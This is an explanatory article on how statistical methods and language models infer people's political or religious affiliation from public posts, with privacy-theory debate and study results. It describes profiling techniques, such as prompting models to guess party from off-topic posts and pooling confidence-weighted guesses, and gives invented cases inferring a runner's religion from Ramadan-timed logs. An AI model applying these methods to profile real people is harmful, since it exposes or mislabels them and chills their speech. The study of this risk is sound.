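# Inferring Group Affiliation from Public Social-Media Posts with Language Models: Privacy Harms and the Risks of Being Labelled

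## What affiliation inference is and how it was done before language models

Affiliation inference means concluding that someone belongs to a group, such as a political party, a church or a protest movement, from material in which they never said so. Researchers have done this statistically with social-media data since the late 2000s. More recently they have begun to use large language models (LLMs), which are trained on very large amounts of text and can read, classify and write text on instruction.

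An invented American posts on a discussion site as harbour_wren. Over a year she compares charging times for her second-hand electric car, tries to sell a spare Taylor Swift ticket, and complains that the county has cut the Sunday hours of a library branch, which she names. She never mentions a party or an election. A reader who knows the United States would still guess that she probably votes Democratic, because electric cars and Taylor Swift are both associated with Democrats, and the library branch places her in a town whose election results are public. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, found that on the forum site Reddit the words "EV" and "Taylor Swift" came disproportionately from Democrats. The reader could also be wrong, since perhaps she bought the car because it was cheap to run, and the ticket for a niece. Lee and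 colleagues also got weaker results from talk about music and sport than from talk about religion or economics.

Such clues work because people's tastes, where they live and their politics are correlated, for reasons that have little to do with politics itself. People befriend others like themselves, settle near them and pick up their habits, so the car someone drives or the singer they like becomes a rough indicator of their politics.

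### Guessing, naming and acting

Group affiliation includes both formal membership and looser alignment, and the group may be political, religious, social or defined only by a shared topic. Attribute inference is the wider task of guessing any personal trait from someone's data, such as harbour_wren's age, home town or vote.

A guess about affiliation, true or false, becomes a label when somebody attaches it to an account or a named person and then stores it, shows it or acts on it. A guess that the reader keeps private affects nobody. Finding the real person behind a pseudonymous account such as harbour_wren is a separate step called deanonymisation, which is unnecessary when people post under their own names. *To Join or Not to Join* (Zheleva and Getoor, 2009) uses a similar distinction from the older privacy literature, between identity disclosure (matching a record to a real person) and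 attribute disclosure (learning something that the person meant to keep private). Attribute disclosure can lead to identity disclosure, because enough correct guesses about an account can reveal its owner. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier finding that a few facts such as location, gender and date of birth single out half of the US population.

What happens to a labelled person depends on who holds the label. A campaign might send them leaflets, an employer might pass over their application, and a government might do much worse. Claims about guessing someone's affiliation, labelling them with it and acting on the label each need their own evidence. A laboratory test of guessing doesn't measure whether anyone was punished, and a list that officials compiled by hand can provide evidence about how listing affects people, but not about language models.

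### How to measure a guess

Suppose an analyst runs a method over 1,000 accounts, 400 of which really belong to members of a group. The counts below are invented.

| | Labelled as member | Not labelled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real members | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Non-members | 60 | 540 | 600 |
| Total | 380 | 620 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the population that belongs to the group, here 400 of 1,000, or 40 per cent. Precision is the share of labelled people who really belong, 320 of 380, or 84 per cent. Recall is the share of members whom the method finds, 320 of 400, or 80 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members who are wrongly labelled as members, 60 of 600, or 10 per cent. Precision matters most to someone reading a list of labelled people, and it falls as the group gets rarer even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same.

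The F1 score combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, the members' F1 is 0.82. This figure ignores the 540 people correctly classified as non-members, so researchers often calculate F1 for each class and average the results to get macro F1. The non-members' F1 is 0.89, which gives a macro F1 of 0.85. With two equally common classes, random guessing gives about 0.5, so a macro F1 of 0.6 is a modest improvement.

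Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 86 per cent here. It is the easiest measure to understand, but also the most likely to mislead. One of Zheleva and Getoor's datasets, from the bookmarking site BibSonomy, contained so many spam accounts that labelling every account a spammer would have been right 92.2 per cent of the time. Their method reached 94 per cent, an improvement of only 1.8 percentage points.

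### Inference from friends and groups

Most of the early work relied on homophily, the tendency of people to connect with others like themselves. If this tendency is strong for a trait, a person's friends reveal that trait even when the person hides it.

Zheleva and Getoor studied sites where users could make their profiles private but their friendships and group memberships often stayed visible. They used these visible links to infer private users' attributes. Their simplest method assigned each private user the most common value among that user's friends. When they tried to predict users' countries on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, guessing the most common country for everybody was right 27.7 per cent of the time. Using friends raised this only to 28.4 per cent, because fewer than a quarter of friendships were between people from the same country. Using group memberships raised it to 63.5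 per cent. When the researchers kept only groups whose members came overwhelmingly from one country, they could predict the country of about half the private users with 83.6 per cent accuracy. One such group had an obscure name that turned out to be the title of a Mexican magazine. From a user's membership in it, they concluded that the user, who claimed to be from all over the world, was most likely from Mexico.

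Zheleva and Getoor's methods were poor at predicting political views. Among 965 first-year students at a small college who had stated their views on Facebook, 56.5 per cent were liberal or very liberal, so calling everyone liberal was right that often. The best method based on friends reached 58.1 per cent, no real improvement. A method that used favourite books, music and films in place of groups reached 45.2 per cent, worse than calling everyone liberal. Zheleva and Getoor suggested that the tastes of first-year students may have little to do with their politics, and that they had too few groups to work with. On that evidence, harbour_wren's concert ticket would have been useless for inferring political views. However, University of Texas researchers who analysed more than 167,000 profiles from the Dallas area found that group memberships and favourite films were among the stronger signs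 of political affiliation, according to ABC News' *'Gaydar' on Facebook* (2009).

ABC News was mainly reporting on a class project by two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Carter Jernigan and Behram Mistree, who applied homophily to sexual orientation. Orientation is a personal trait and not an affiliation in the usual sense, but the technique applies directly to affiliation. The students compared the friends of men in the MIT network who had stated their orientation (1,544 straight, 21 bisexual and 33 gay). Marcus (2009), in *‘Too much information’*, reported that the share of gay men among friends was between 3 and 18.3 times as high for gay men as for straight men. The students then ran their program on 947 men who had not stated their orientation. They could check the results only against ten men whom they personally knew to be gay, and the program identified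 all ten. This tests recall on ten people but leaves precision unknown, since the students could not find out how many of the other men the program had labelled wrongly. The method worked less well for women and for bisexual people.

Homophily also varies by trait. The Stanford researcher Johan Ugander told Stanford News (2018) that people's friends do not tend to predict their gender, but their friends' friends do. Zheleva and Getoor's results fit this. Counting the genders of a student's friends predicted the student's gender no better than chance, while a classifier that treated each friend as a separate clue, and so could learn from other people with the same friend, was 68.6 per cent accurate.

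### Inference from Likes and from other people's posts

The best-known study of the period used Facebook Likes instead of friend lists. For *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) recruited 58,466 American volunteers who shared their Likes, the public marks of approval that users give to pages, products and musicians. They built a table of users against 55,814 Likes and compressed it into 100 underlying dimensions. They used these dimensions to fit a statistical model for each trait on people whose answers they already knew, then tested it on other people. The models scored 85 per cent for telling Democrats from Republicans and 82 per cent for telling Christians from Muslims.

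These figures are areas under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that the model correctly ranks two people picked at random, one from each class. Newspapers and later papers often report an AUC of 85 per cent as if 85 in every 100 labels were right. Ninety per cent of the people in the religion sample were Christian, so a program that labelled everybody Christian would have been right 90 per cent of the time but would have had an AUC of only 50 per cent. Nor does the AUC alone give the precision of a list of supposed Muslims drawn up from Likes, which is the share of people on the list who are Muslim.

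Still, the study showed that the clues need not be obvious. Fewer than 5 per cent of the users labelled as gay had Liked an explicitly gay page, and people who Liked Hello Kitty were more likely to hold Democratic views. A single Like gave the model some useful information, and each further Like added less than the one before.

Results like these depend heavily on which users are tested. *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter* (Cohen and Ruths, 2013) showed that researchers had been testing their methods on unusually easy cases. Standard methods with reported accuracies above 90 per cent reached barely 65 per cent on ordinary users. *Predicting Political Ideology from Digital Footprints* (Kitchener, Anantharama and colleagues, 2022) studied about 91,000 Reddit users from a forum where people display their result on a political quiz beside their names. Using only their activity in non-political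 forums, it predicted whether they were economically left or right with up to 90.63 per cent accuracy, and their position on the social dimension with up to 83.09 per cent. People who display their ideology are probably easier to classify than people who do not. Surprisingly by today's standards, adding the text of users' comments barely helped, because where people posted was more informative than anything the researchers' methods could extract from what they wrote.

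Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017), in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, tested the limits of homophily by asking how much a person's contacts reveal when the person's own posts are missing. They collected about 30 million tweets from 927 people and the 15 accounts that each of them mentioned most, and estimated how often an ideal program could correctly guess the next word a person would write. Posts from eight or nine contacts predicted the next word as well as the person's own past posts did. Extrapolating to many contacts, they estimated a maximum accuracy of about 61 per cent from contacts alone and 64 per cent with the person's own posts added. The study's widely quoted figure, that 95 per cent of the achievable accuracy is available without any data from the person, is the ratio of these two estimates.

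The 95 per cent figure overstates how much a person's contacts add. Posts by random strangers had a ceiling of 51.2 per cent, because much of what anyone writes is ordinary English and the day's news, so real contacts add closer to ten percentage points. The study also concerns predicting words, not party affiliation, and it sets an upper bound without building a program that reaches it. It argues that the same approach could be used to profile someone, since a model of a person's likely words can also estimate how likely they are to make a given remark about a party. If so, harbour_wren could still be profiled after deleting her account, as long as her friends kept posting.

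### What language models changed

Every method above needed people whose affiliation the researchers already knew. Kosinski and colleagues used tens of thousands of volunteers, and Kitchener and colleagues used 91,000 quiz-takers. Each method also needed someone who could build the model, and the model worked only on the type of data it was trained on, so one trained on Likes could not infer affiliation from the text of a post.

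A language model has already learned the associations from its training text. Lee and colleagues write that profiling people used to be work for data experts and now takes a simple prompt. In *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages*, Törnberg (2023) gave GPT-4 500 tweets by US senators and a one-paragraph prompt telling it to guess each writer's party, with no examples to learn from. GPT-4 was more accurate than two political scientists and than the pooled answers of ten paid online workers per tweet. Senators' jobs involve writing as partisans, though, so the result does not carry over to harbour_wren.

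Language models also made inference cheaper. Staab and colleagues spent roughly 112 hours labelling 520 Reddit profiles by hand for eight traits, including age, income and location but not political party, and they estimate that the models did such work about 100 times more cheaply and 240 times faster. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of the field, concludes that the risk is not unique to language models, which mainly speed it up. That is fair for a single guess, since the experiment compared the models with human readers. But it underrates how many more people become worth guessing about when the work is faster, including people like harbour_wren, whose year of posts nobody would pay an analyst to read.

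Language models can also give reasons for their inferences. Staab and colleagues asked for the reasoning behind each one, and in one example GPT-4 placed a commuter in Melbourne because the person had mentioned waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre particularly associated with that city. When Törnberg's model labelled a senator who had tweeted a psalm as probably Republican, the reason given was that Republicans are more likely to stress their faith in public. A reader can check the claim about Melbourne, but the remark about the psalm is a generalisation about a party, though correct in this case. Törnberg cautions that nobody knows what process produced the model's answers. A written reason makes a guess more persuasive even if the model did not use that reason to reach it.

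Anyone can now guess affiliation without known cases, but measuring how often the guesses are right still requires people whose affiliation is certain. Törnberg insists on such checks for every new task, though someone compiling a list can skip them. The model's answers are unlikely to show which guesses are doubtful because, as he notes, language models seldom indicate uncertainty where a human coder would. He told GPT-4 to make its best guess even when a message held too little information, and he considered some of the tweets nearly impossible to classify, such as a senator's lament for a dead friend.

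## Arguments from theory: why a label can harm when every post was public

harbour_wren published every post from which a reader could guess her party, so it is fair to ask what she loses when somebody guesses it. Philosophers and legal scholars were arguing about this well before language models, and they disagree both on whether the guess wrongs her and on why.

The question is harder when the label is a religion, and one more invented account can illustrate all the arguments. hill_repeats keeps his training log on a public running forum. He posts about distances, start times, sore calves and shoes, and has never mentioned religion. For about a month each year, he runs only at night and more slowly, and that month starts ten or eleven days earlier each year, as does Ramadan, the Muslim month of daytime fasting. Anyone who compares three years of his logs might conclude that he is Muslim,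 but they might be wrong, since he could be keeping a fasting friend company.

### The case that no privacy is lost

hill_repeats put his logs where anyone could read them, and the dates of Ramadan are public too. A reader who puts the two together has opened nothing that he had closed. People draw conclusions like this about colleagues and neighbours all day long, and nobody could stop them without policing thought and conversation.

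The fullest defence of this position is Mainz's *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* (2022). His Inference Principle holds that someone who obtains information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In his main example, Jones tells his neighbour Tim, a data scientist, all about his pickup truck. Tim trains a model on public data, finds that owners of that truck mostly vote Republican, and concludes that Jones very probably does too. Although Jones would rather Tim didn't know, he told Tim about the truck himself, and Tim learned the voting pattern legitimately, so Mainz sees no step that wrongs Jones. Mainz takes the structure of the argument from the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a distribution of goods is just if it arose from a just starting point by just steps.

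Mainz also argues that if Tim wrongs Jones merely by concluding something about him, then people can violate one another's rights just by thinking, which most philosophers deny. He quotes Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose 1975 essay on privacy still frames much of the debate, as holding that nobody violates a man's right to privacy "by simply knowing something about him". *The impossibility of a moral right to privacy* goes further and argues that acquiring information is not an action at all, so there can be rights against certain ways of getting information and certain uses of it, but none against others coming to have it.

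The freedom to think something does not by itself include the freedom to tell others. Posting "hill_repeats is Muslim" is an action that can have victims. Mainz defends it with a separate argument, that a person who waives privacy over some facts also waives it over whatever people infer from them, because information is, in logicians' terms, "closed under entailment". This is the weakest part of his case. The logs entail that hill_repeats ran at night in certain weeks, but at best they show that he is probably Muslim. Mainz says it makes no difference whether an inference is strictly deductive. That is true for the right to think, but it is hard to see how publishing a running log could give up a claim over something that the log leaves open.

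The principle also has limits that Mainz states himself. It does not cover inferences from illegitimately obtained facts, and he is ready to concede that much of the personal information behind real inferences was obtained that way. He suggests that asking people for facts in order to draw a conclusion they cannot foresee, and would not want drawn, may count as deception. A running app that asked for start times in order to find Muslims would be an example. He also stipulates that the inference is correct, and he allows that using an inference may be wrong, for instance if a campaign manipulates voters with it. So the principle defends drawing a correct inference from legitimately obtained facts, but leaves open what anyone may then do to hill_repeats.

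### Whether a public post gives up what others can infer from it

On Rumbold and Wilson's view in *Privacy Rights and Public Information* (2018), hill_repeats has waived only his privacy over his running. Thomson argued that someone who absent-mindedly leaves a private picture where visitors will see it waives the right that they not look. Rumbold and Wilson reply that people waive rights only on purpose. A driver who leaves the keys in the car is careless but still owns the car. They extend this argument to conclusions that a person did not know others could draw. In their example, a famous actress posts her DNA online to promote medical research, unaware that it reveals a rare genetic disorder. A researcher discovers the disorder and goes to the newspapers. The actress meant to publish her DNA but not her disorder, so on their view the researcher violates her right to privacy.

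Mainz has two replies. One is that consent may depend on what people communicate, in which case they can give it without meaning to, and that many people now know companies draw conclusions from what they share. That may be true of shopping, but it is much less plausible that a runner could foresee what his start times would reveal.

The other reply is that the view has absurd consequences. If Tim knows that Jones hides his politics, and knows that he won't be able to help inferring them, then Tim ought to cover his ears when Jones talks about the truck. Rumbold and Wilson anticipated this objection. In their example, Sherlock Holmes meets Annabel at a party and deduces from her stories that she is ill. They accept that he infringes her right to privacy if he makes the effort to deduce this while knowing that she wants it kept secret. They add three qualifications. An infringement can be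 justified overall, as when a detective looks into a suspect's private life. The duty not to infer lapses when a person cannot help inferring, although the duty not to tell others remains. And people need to hold back only when they have reason to think that the person would want the fact kept private.

The lapsing duty fits the case of hill_repeats well. A Muslim runner on the same forum might recognise the pattern at a glance, as involuntarily as one overhears a quarrel next door. He does nothing wrong by noticing, but he should keep it to himself. An analyst who pastes three years of logs into a language model does not have the same excuse, because he chose to analyse them.

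Annabel's case is less decisive than it looks, because Brian both deduces her illness and tells the newspapers. When Holmes only deduces it, most people's sense that something is wrong is much weaker. If Brian's act is wrong mostly because he tells the newspapers, Mainz could be right about private guesses and the question of labels would still be open.

The philosopher Lauritz Munch has a better argument against guessing itself, which Mainz mentions, though he says a full answer is beyond the scope of his paper. Using an X-ray device to read the documents in someone's safe seems plainly wrong, and Munch sees no good reason to judge learning the same contents by statistical inference differently. Mainz briefly answers that the statistician started from facts he was entitled to have. This will not satisfy anyone who thinks the wrong lies in learning the secret, however it is learned. On Munch's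 view, a method that is nearly always right is more troubling than one that is often wrong, because it is closer to the X-ray.

Rumbold and Wilson's test of what a person would want kept private gives sensible results in some cases. They think that detecting flu from tweets is acceptable, since few people hide having flu, but that detecting suicidal thoughts is not. In 2014 the Samaritans, a British and Irish suicide-prevention charity, launched Radar, an app that monitored the public tweets of everyone a user followed and alerted the user when somebody seemed to be in distress. The people it monitored had not agreed to this and did not know. The charity said that all the data was public, "so user privacy is not an issue". A petition against the app appeared within a couple of days, and the charity withdrew the app permanently nine days after the launch. The anger shows that many people reject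 the idea that anything public is open to analysis, but not that they are right.

Religion is harder to classify as private than flu or despair, because many believers are open about it and some have strong reasons not to be. Rumbold and Wilson discuss a photograph of an Orthodox Jewish woman with her hair down, which a villager in rural England might never suspect was private. They conclude that an observer must consider whether the person belongs to a minority with its own norms. Applied to hill_repeats, this advice is circular, because an analyst would have to guess that he is Muslim to work out whether he would mind the guess.

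### The setting of a post and the sum of many

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2004) argues that information should move according to the norms of the setting in which people share it. Those norms depend on the kind of information, whom it is about, who sends and receives it, and the terms on which they share it. Her argument does not rest on what a person intended. In an example from the "Privacy" section of *Bit by Bit*, many patients would not mind their doctor sending their records to another doctor but would object if the doctor sold them to a marketing company. The records are the same in both cases, so calling them private or public does not explain why these patients object only to the sale.

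On the forum, hill_repeats shares his training logs with other runners so that they can compare them with their own. A runner who remarks that he is slower at night stays within those terms. But if someone infers his religion from the logs and sells that label to employers, the kind of information, the recipients and the terms have all changed, even though every post was public. Nissenbaum holds that surveillance in public can violate privacy for this reason, and calls it an injustice and even a form of tyranny.

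An obvious weakness of the theory is that norms change. If every runner comes to expect companies to copy the forum, the copying starts to look normal. Nissenbaum answers that the expectations worth protecting are more than habits and also support the moral and political principles a society lives by. Her answer comes from a passage in her book *Privacy in Context* that Internet2, an American university networking consortium, reproduces. It helps with religion, since a country that values freedom of worship has a reason to object to lists of worshippers however common they become. It helps less with deciding what an open forum's norms are when its readers include runners, researchers and search engines. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a critique, describes the theory as perhaps the dominant one among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science, although American state privacy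 laws still mostly rely on notifying people and letting them choose.

Nissenbaum and Mainz conflict less than they seem to. Mainz's Inference Principle applies only to information that someone obtained legitimately, and he deliberately takes no position on what that requires. If Nissenbaum is right that harvesting a running forum for an unrelated purpose breaks the forum's norms, then the logs were not obtained legitimately, and the analyst cannot use the principle to defend inferences from them.

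Another objection is that gathering scattered facts about a person can reveal more than the facts did separately. Daniel Solove, an American legal scholar, calls this aggregation. No single post by hill_repeats reveals his religion, because plenty of people run at night. The pattern appears only when someone has all three years of his posts. Rumbold and Wilson describe a program called Creepy that did the same with locations. Given a Twitter or Flickr username, it downloaded the person's posts and photographs, extracted the coordinates that phones often attach to pictures without the owner knowing, and drew a map. A single point revealed little, but the clusters showed where the person lived and worked.

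Aggregation directly challenges the argument Mainz takes from Nozick, that harmless steps can only lead to a harmless result. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, gives an example about groups of people that applies just as well to posts. Every book in a pile may be light enough to lift while the pile is too heavy to move. Mainz could answer that a friend who has followed hill_repeats for three years has also seen every post, and has done nothing wrong. But the friend remembers only some of the posts, and only because he was interested. People used to have some protection because reading everything a stranger had written was tedious. Language models leave little of that protection because they read far faster than people.

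### When other people's posts do the revealing

hill_repeats could delete his logs. Suppose that he does, and stays on the forum only to read, following six runners who post every year about training while fasting. They have all chosen to be open about their religion. A program can now guess his from theirs.

Munch and Mainz write in *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies* that philosophers call such cases privacy dependencies. In his earlier paper, Mainz considers a person with no Facebook account who sees advertisements for the party they secretly support, because Facebook has worked out their politics from what their friends shared. He does not think the inference violates their privacy. Anyone who knows a quiet woman with six outspoken friends will form a view of her politics, he says, and if that violated her rights, everybody would be violating everybody's rights all the time.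 He adds that Facebook may have done wrong earlier, when it encouraged users to hand over their friends' contact details.

This is a fair defence of the acquaintance who guesses, but it also implies that hill_repeats cannot prevent the guess. Consent is supposed to let people decide what others may learn about them. Here, the people who consented were the six runners, and each agreed to share only their own religion.

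Mühlhoff (2021), in *Predictive privacy*, builds a separate principle on this problem. By his definition, a prediction violates someone's predictive privacy if it estimates sensitive information about them from the data of many other people, against their will or without their knowledge, and leads to decisions that affect anybody's well-being or freedom. The prediction doesn't have to be accurate, and no one has to learn anything from it, since it is enough for a program to quietly treat hill_repeats differently.

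Mühlhoff's main objection is to what he calls crossing the prediction gap. Suppose that 70 per cent of runners with logs like hill_repeats's are Muslim. A program that writes "Muslim" beside his name turns a fact about those runners into a statement about him and ignores the 30 per cent who are not Muslim. Mainz's Tim concluded only that Jones was very likely to vote Republican, but a campaign's database would probably record the party and not the likelihood. Mühlhoff proposes that people should see the probabilities behind predictions about them, and that a program should be able to return "not predictable". Törnberg's prompt did not allow that answer, because it demanded a best guess every time.

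Applied strictly, the principle would rule out many uses of prediction, because Mühlhoff thinks it is generally wrong to treat people on the basis of predictions, even reasonable ones. He accepts that societies have to weigh the principle against the benefits of prediction case by case, and he counts the finding that smoking is linked to cancer among those benefits. His condition that a prediction must lead to decisions also brings him close to Mainz, who agrees that using an inference can be wrong. They disagree about whether to call that wrong a breach of privacy. This matters for the law, because Mainz thinks privacy law should probably leave inferences from legitimately obtained information alone, while Mühlhoff wants data-protection and human-rights law to recognise predictive privacy.

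In their edited collection *Group Privacy*, Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot (2017) argue that groups have a right to privacy, even if their members never learn that the groups exist. Rules about personal data assume that analysts are interested in individuals, but large-scale analysis mostly sorts people into categories and acts on the categories. The editors argue that this sorting creates the group. Someone who searches the forum for people who run at night during Ramadan creates a group that includes both hill_repeats and anyone who was keeping a friend company.

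It is not obvious how a group can have a right that its members do not each have. In his chapter of the book, Floridi gives the example of a private funeral. No mourner has a separate right to one, and it makes more sense to say that the family and friends hold the right together. But mourners know one another and can turn a stranger away, unlike people whom a program has sorted into a group. Floridi replies that if the profiling comes to light, it gives them the common cause they need to act as a group. That depends on somebody discovering the profiling, so it does less to protect people who never learn that they were sorted.

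### How a label does harm

A label can hurt hill_repeats in several ways whichever of these theories is right, and the label's accuracy affects these harms differently.

Exposure is the simplest harm, and it requires a true label. Rumbold and Wilson adopt the philosopher Andrei Marmor's view that privacy protects a reasonable measure of control over how people present themselves to different audiences. hill_repeats may be open about his faith at the mosque and silent about it at work, where his manager dislikes Muslims. A true label takes that choice away from him and gives the manager information to act on. More accurate methods make this harm more common.

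A false label does harm in a different way. If hill_repeats was only keeping a friend company, he has to prove that he is not a Muslim, and hardly anybody has a document that proves that. Denying it doesn't help, because someone hiding their religion would also deny it. He cannot correct the evidence either, since every entry in the log is true. Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, trace much of the public worry about algorithms to inferences that people cannot "predict, understand, or refute". The labeller is also unlikely to notice the mistake. Mühlhoff points out that an employer learns about the bad hires that a program recommended but seldom about the good applicants it rejected. Mainz's defence does not cover this case, because he assumes that the inference is correct. He mentions the older legal theory that spreading falsehoods about people can invade their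 privacy and finds it strange, but losing a job over a false label is just as harmful if it doesn't count as a privacy violation.

Exposure and false labelling usually occur together, in proportions that depend on the method and the base rate. Suppose 100 of the forum's 10,000 members are Muslim, and a program correctly identifies 80 of them but also labels 5 per cent of the other members as Muslim. It exposes 80 people and mislabels 495. A better program that identifies 95 and wrongly labels only 1 per cent of the others exposes 95 people and mislabels 99. The better program mislabels hundreds fewer people, but it is worse for the Muslims who wanted to keep their religion private.

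Guilt by association adds a further inference, that someone who belongs to a group shares the blame for what other members have said or done. Somebody reads "Muslim" beside a runner's name, thinks of an attack in the news, and treats him as a possible sympathiser. This inference is just as bad when the label is true, so more accurate labelling doesn't fix it. Suspicion can also spread to the runner's friends. People tend to befriend others like themselves (homophily), which is why a classifier can use friends to infer someone's group. Anyone who distrusts the group may reason the same way and suspect the runner's training partners, even if they have no label of their own.

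A chilling effect occurs when people hold back lawful speech or association because they fear being watched or punished. The belief that somebody might apply a label is enough to cause it. If hill_repeats hears that employers are scanning forums for signs of religion, he may stop posting his start times, or stop posting altogether. A method's errors widen the effect, because people who are not Muslim then have a reason to avoid looking as if they were. Obscure methods also widen it, because people don't know what to avoid. Someone who fears a keyword filter can avoid the keywords, but nobody can list in advance all the innocent details from which a language model might infer a religion, so the only sure precaution is to say less about everything. Mainz suggests that people who share things online should sometimes have been more careful, but if everyone took that advice, the result would be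 a chilling effect. Labelling that stays secret chills nobody, though it can harm people in other ways. Some of the evidence on how often people hold back comes from lawsuits.

The remaining harm falls on the group itself. Suppose the forum has a yearly thread where Muslim runners swap advice about training while fasting. If enough of them become wary of being labelled, the thread goes quiet and newcomers no longer find it. Each runner loses a little useful advice, and the group loses a meeting place that no member owned individually or can restore by posting alone. Floridi's idea of a right held by the group is meant to cover this kind of loss, which can happen even if every label is wrong, or before anyone has applied one.

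Mühlhoff holds that all users have a duty to ensure that the data they give to platforms does not lead to the mistreatment of others. This is a modest demand for most people, but it could require the six runners who post openly about Ramadan to keep quiet for the sake of the members who don't. Their silence would close the thread, just as fear would.

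## Laboratory tests: how well language models infer affiliation from posts

Most of the people whose affiliation researchers know for certain have announced it somewhere, so the laboratory evidence is strongest for open partisans and weakest for people like harbour_wren and hill_repeats.

### Personal traits from Reddit comments

In the first broad test, Staab and colleagues gave nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, the comments that 520 Reddit users had posted between 2012 and early 2016, and asked the models to infer eight traits. They modelled the list of traits on American census data, and it did not include affiliation. The best model's first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right about 95 per cent of the time.

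Some features of the test made it easy. The comments came from 381 forums where people were likely to give away personal details. No outside record existed to check the answers against, so a guess counted as right if it matched what human labellers had concluded from the same profile, and the test left out any trait the labellers could not find. The labellers rated each trait's difficulty on a five-point scale, and 872 of their 1,184 labels fell in the two easiest grades. The models' task was harder in one respect, because they saw only the comments, while the labellers could also see the forum names and search the web for difficult cases.

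The result still bears on affiliation, because several of the eight traits, such as location, are clues to it.

### Guessing party from talk about other things

Lee and colleagues (March 2026) directly tested whether a model could infer people's political party, particularly from conversations about other topics. They found people whose party they knew in two places.

Debate.org was a website where one user argued for a proposition and another argued against it. Of its 42,906 debaters, 3,511 stated on their profiles that they preferred one of the two main American parties (1,735 Democrats and 1,776 Republicans). Lee and colleagues merged everything a person wrote in one debate into a single text, which gave them 22,265 texts from 2007 to 2018. The site sorted its debates into 23 categories, such as religion, economics and fashion. Everything outside the politics category counted as general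 discussion.

Reddit users do not state a party on their profiles, so the researchers inferred it from where people posted. They collected comments from two partisan forums, r/Conservative and r/democrats, in September 2024. They dropped anyone whose comments there had received more downvotes than upvotes on average, since a visitor who came to argue would probably be unpopular. They then drew 1,000 of the remaining users per forum and collected up to 100 recent comments by each from outside the two partisan forums. Removing very short and very long comments left 1,992 users. The researchers combined each user's comments in a given forum into one text.

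Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the writer's position was closer to the Republican or the Democratic Party, and how confident it was on a scale from 1 to 5. They allowed no other answer. They asked the same question of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta that people can run on their own computers, but had to show it two worked examples because it often failed to answer in the required format without them. Neither model saw the names of the forums, which was a real handicap because Kitchener and colleagues' earlier study of Reddit had found that where people posted was more informative than their words.

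### Combining many guesses into one

A model that reads one text at a time produces many guesses about the same person, and they often disagree. Lee and colleagues compared three ways of settling on one party per user. Suppose that GPT-4o read a year of harbour_wren's posts, divided by forum, and gave these invented answers:

| Forum topic | Guess | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | Democratic | 4 |
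| County news | Democratic | 4 |
| Concert tickets | Democratic | 3 |
| Dog training | Republican | 2 |
| Baking | Republican | 1 |
| Home repair | Republican | 1 |
| Fishing | Republican | 1 |

A majority vote counts every text equally. The model classified four of her texts as Republican and three as Democratic, so the vote labels her a Republican, even though the model had little confidence in those four guesses.

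A confidence-weighted average weights each guess by its confidence rating. The ratings add up to 11 for the Democratic guesses and 5 for the Republican ones, so this method classifies her as a Democrat.

The maximum-confidence method keeps only the user's highest-rated texts. Here the highest rating is 4, and both texts with that rating point to the Democrats, so the method again classifies her as a Democrat.

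The last method, maximum confidence, relies on very little evidence. If harbour_wren also typed out a paragraph from a Republican leaflet to complain about it, the model might mistake the paragraph for her own opinion and rate its guess 5. The method would then count only that text and label her a Republican. The weighted average would still give the right answer, but only by 11 to 10. The maximum-confidence method kept similarly few texts in the study. The Reddit users had about 23 texts each, and with GPT-4o the method kept an average of 2.4 of them.

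### What the models got right

The scores below are macro F1, on which random guessing between two equally common parties gives about 0.5. Lee and colleagues trained ten older, conventional classifiers on four fifths of the data and tested them on the remaining fifth. For these, each column of the table gives only the best score of the ten.

| | Debate.org, political | Debate.org, general | Reddit, political | Reddit, general |
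|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, single texts | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o, users, majority vote | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o, users, confidence-weighted | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o, users, maximum confidence | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, users, maximum confidence | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Best older classifier, users | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

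harbour_wren's posts belong in the last column. Because the two parties were almost equally represented, a score of 0.69 means roughly that GPT-4o assigned the right party to seven users in ten, where a coin would have managed five. The other three in ten, or about 600 of the 1,992 users, would have come out with the wrong party. So the models do find politics in talk about other things, and they are also wrong about a large minority of committed partisans.

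Predictions from single texts in general discussion were weak, and most of the improvement on Reddit came from pooling a person's texts and using the confidence ratings. The ratings helped the weaker model, Llama, even more. On Reddit's general texts, it scored 0.53 by majority vote, barely better than chance, and 0.64 when it counted only the texts it rated most confidently. Pooling helped less on Debate.org, where each person had fewer texts, about six on average.

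GPT-4o's lead over the older classifiers is less clear than it appears from the table. On single general texts from Debate.org, the best older classifier did not differ significantly from GPT-4o. On Reddit's general texts, GPT-4o beat the best older classifier by only 0.64 to 0.62 when both used a majority vote. Lee and colleagues tested the older classifiers only with the majority vote, reasoning that they produce no confidence scores. But some of them, such as logistic regression, do output probabilities, and using these might have narrowed the gap. Still, GPT-4o's results were similar or better, and it did not need the older classifiers' training on about 1,600 labelled Reddit users.

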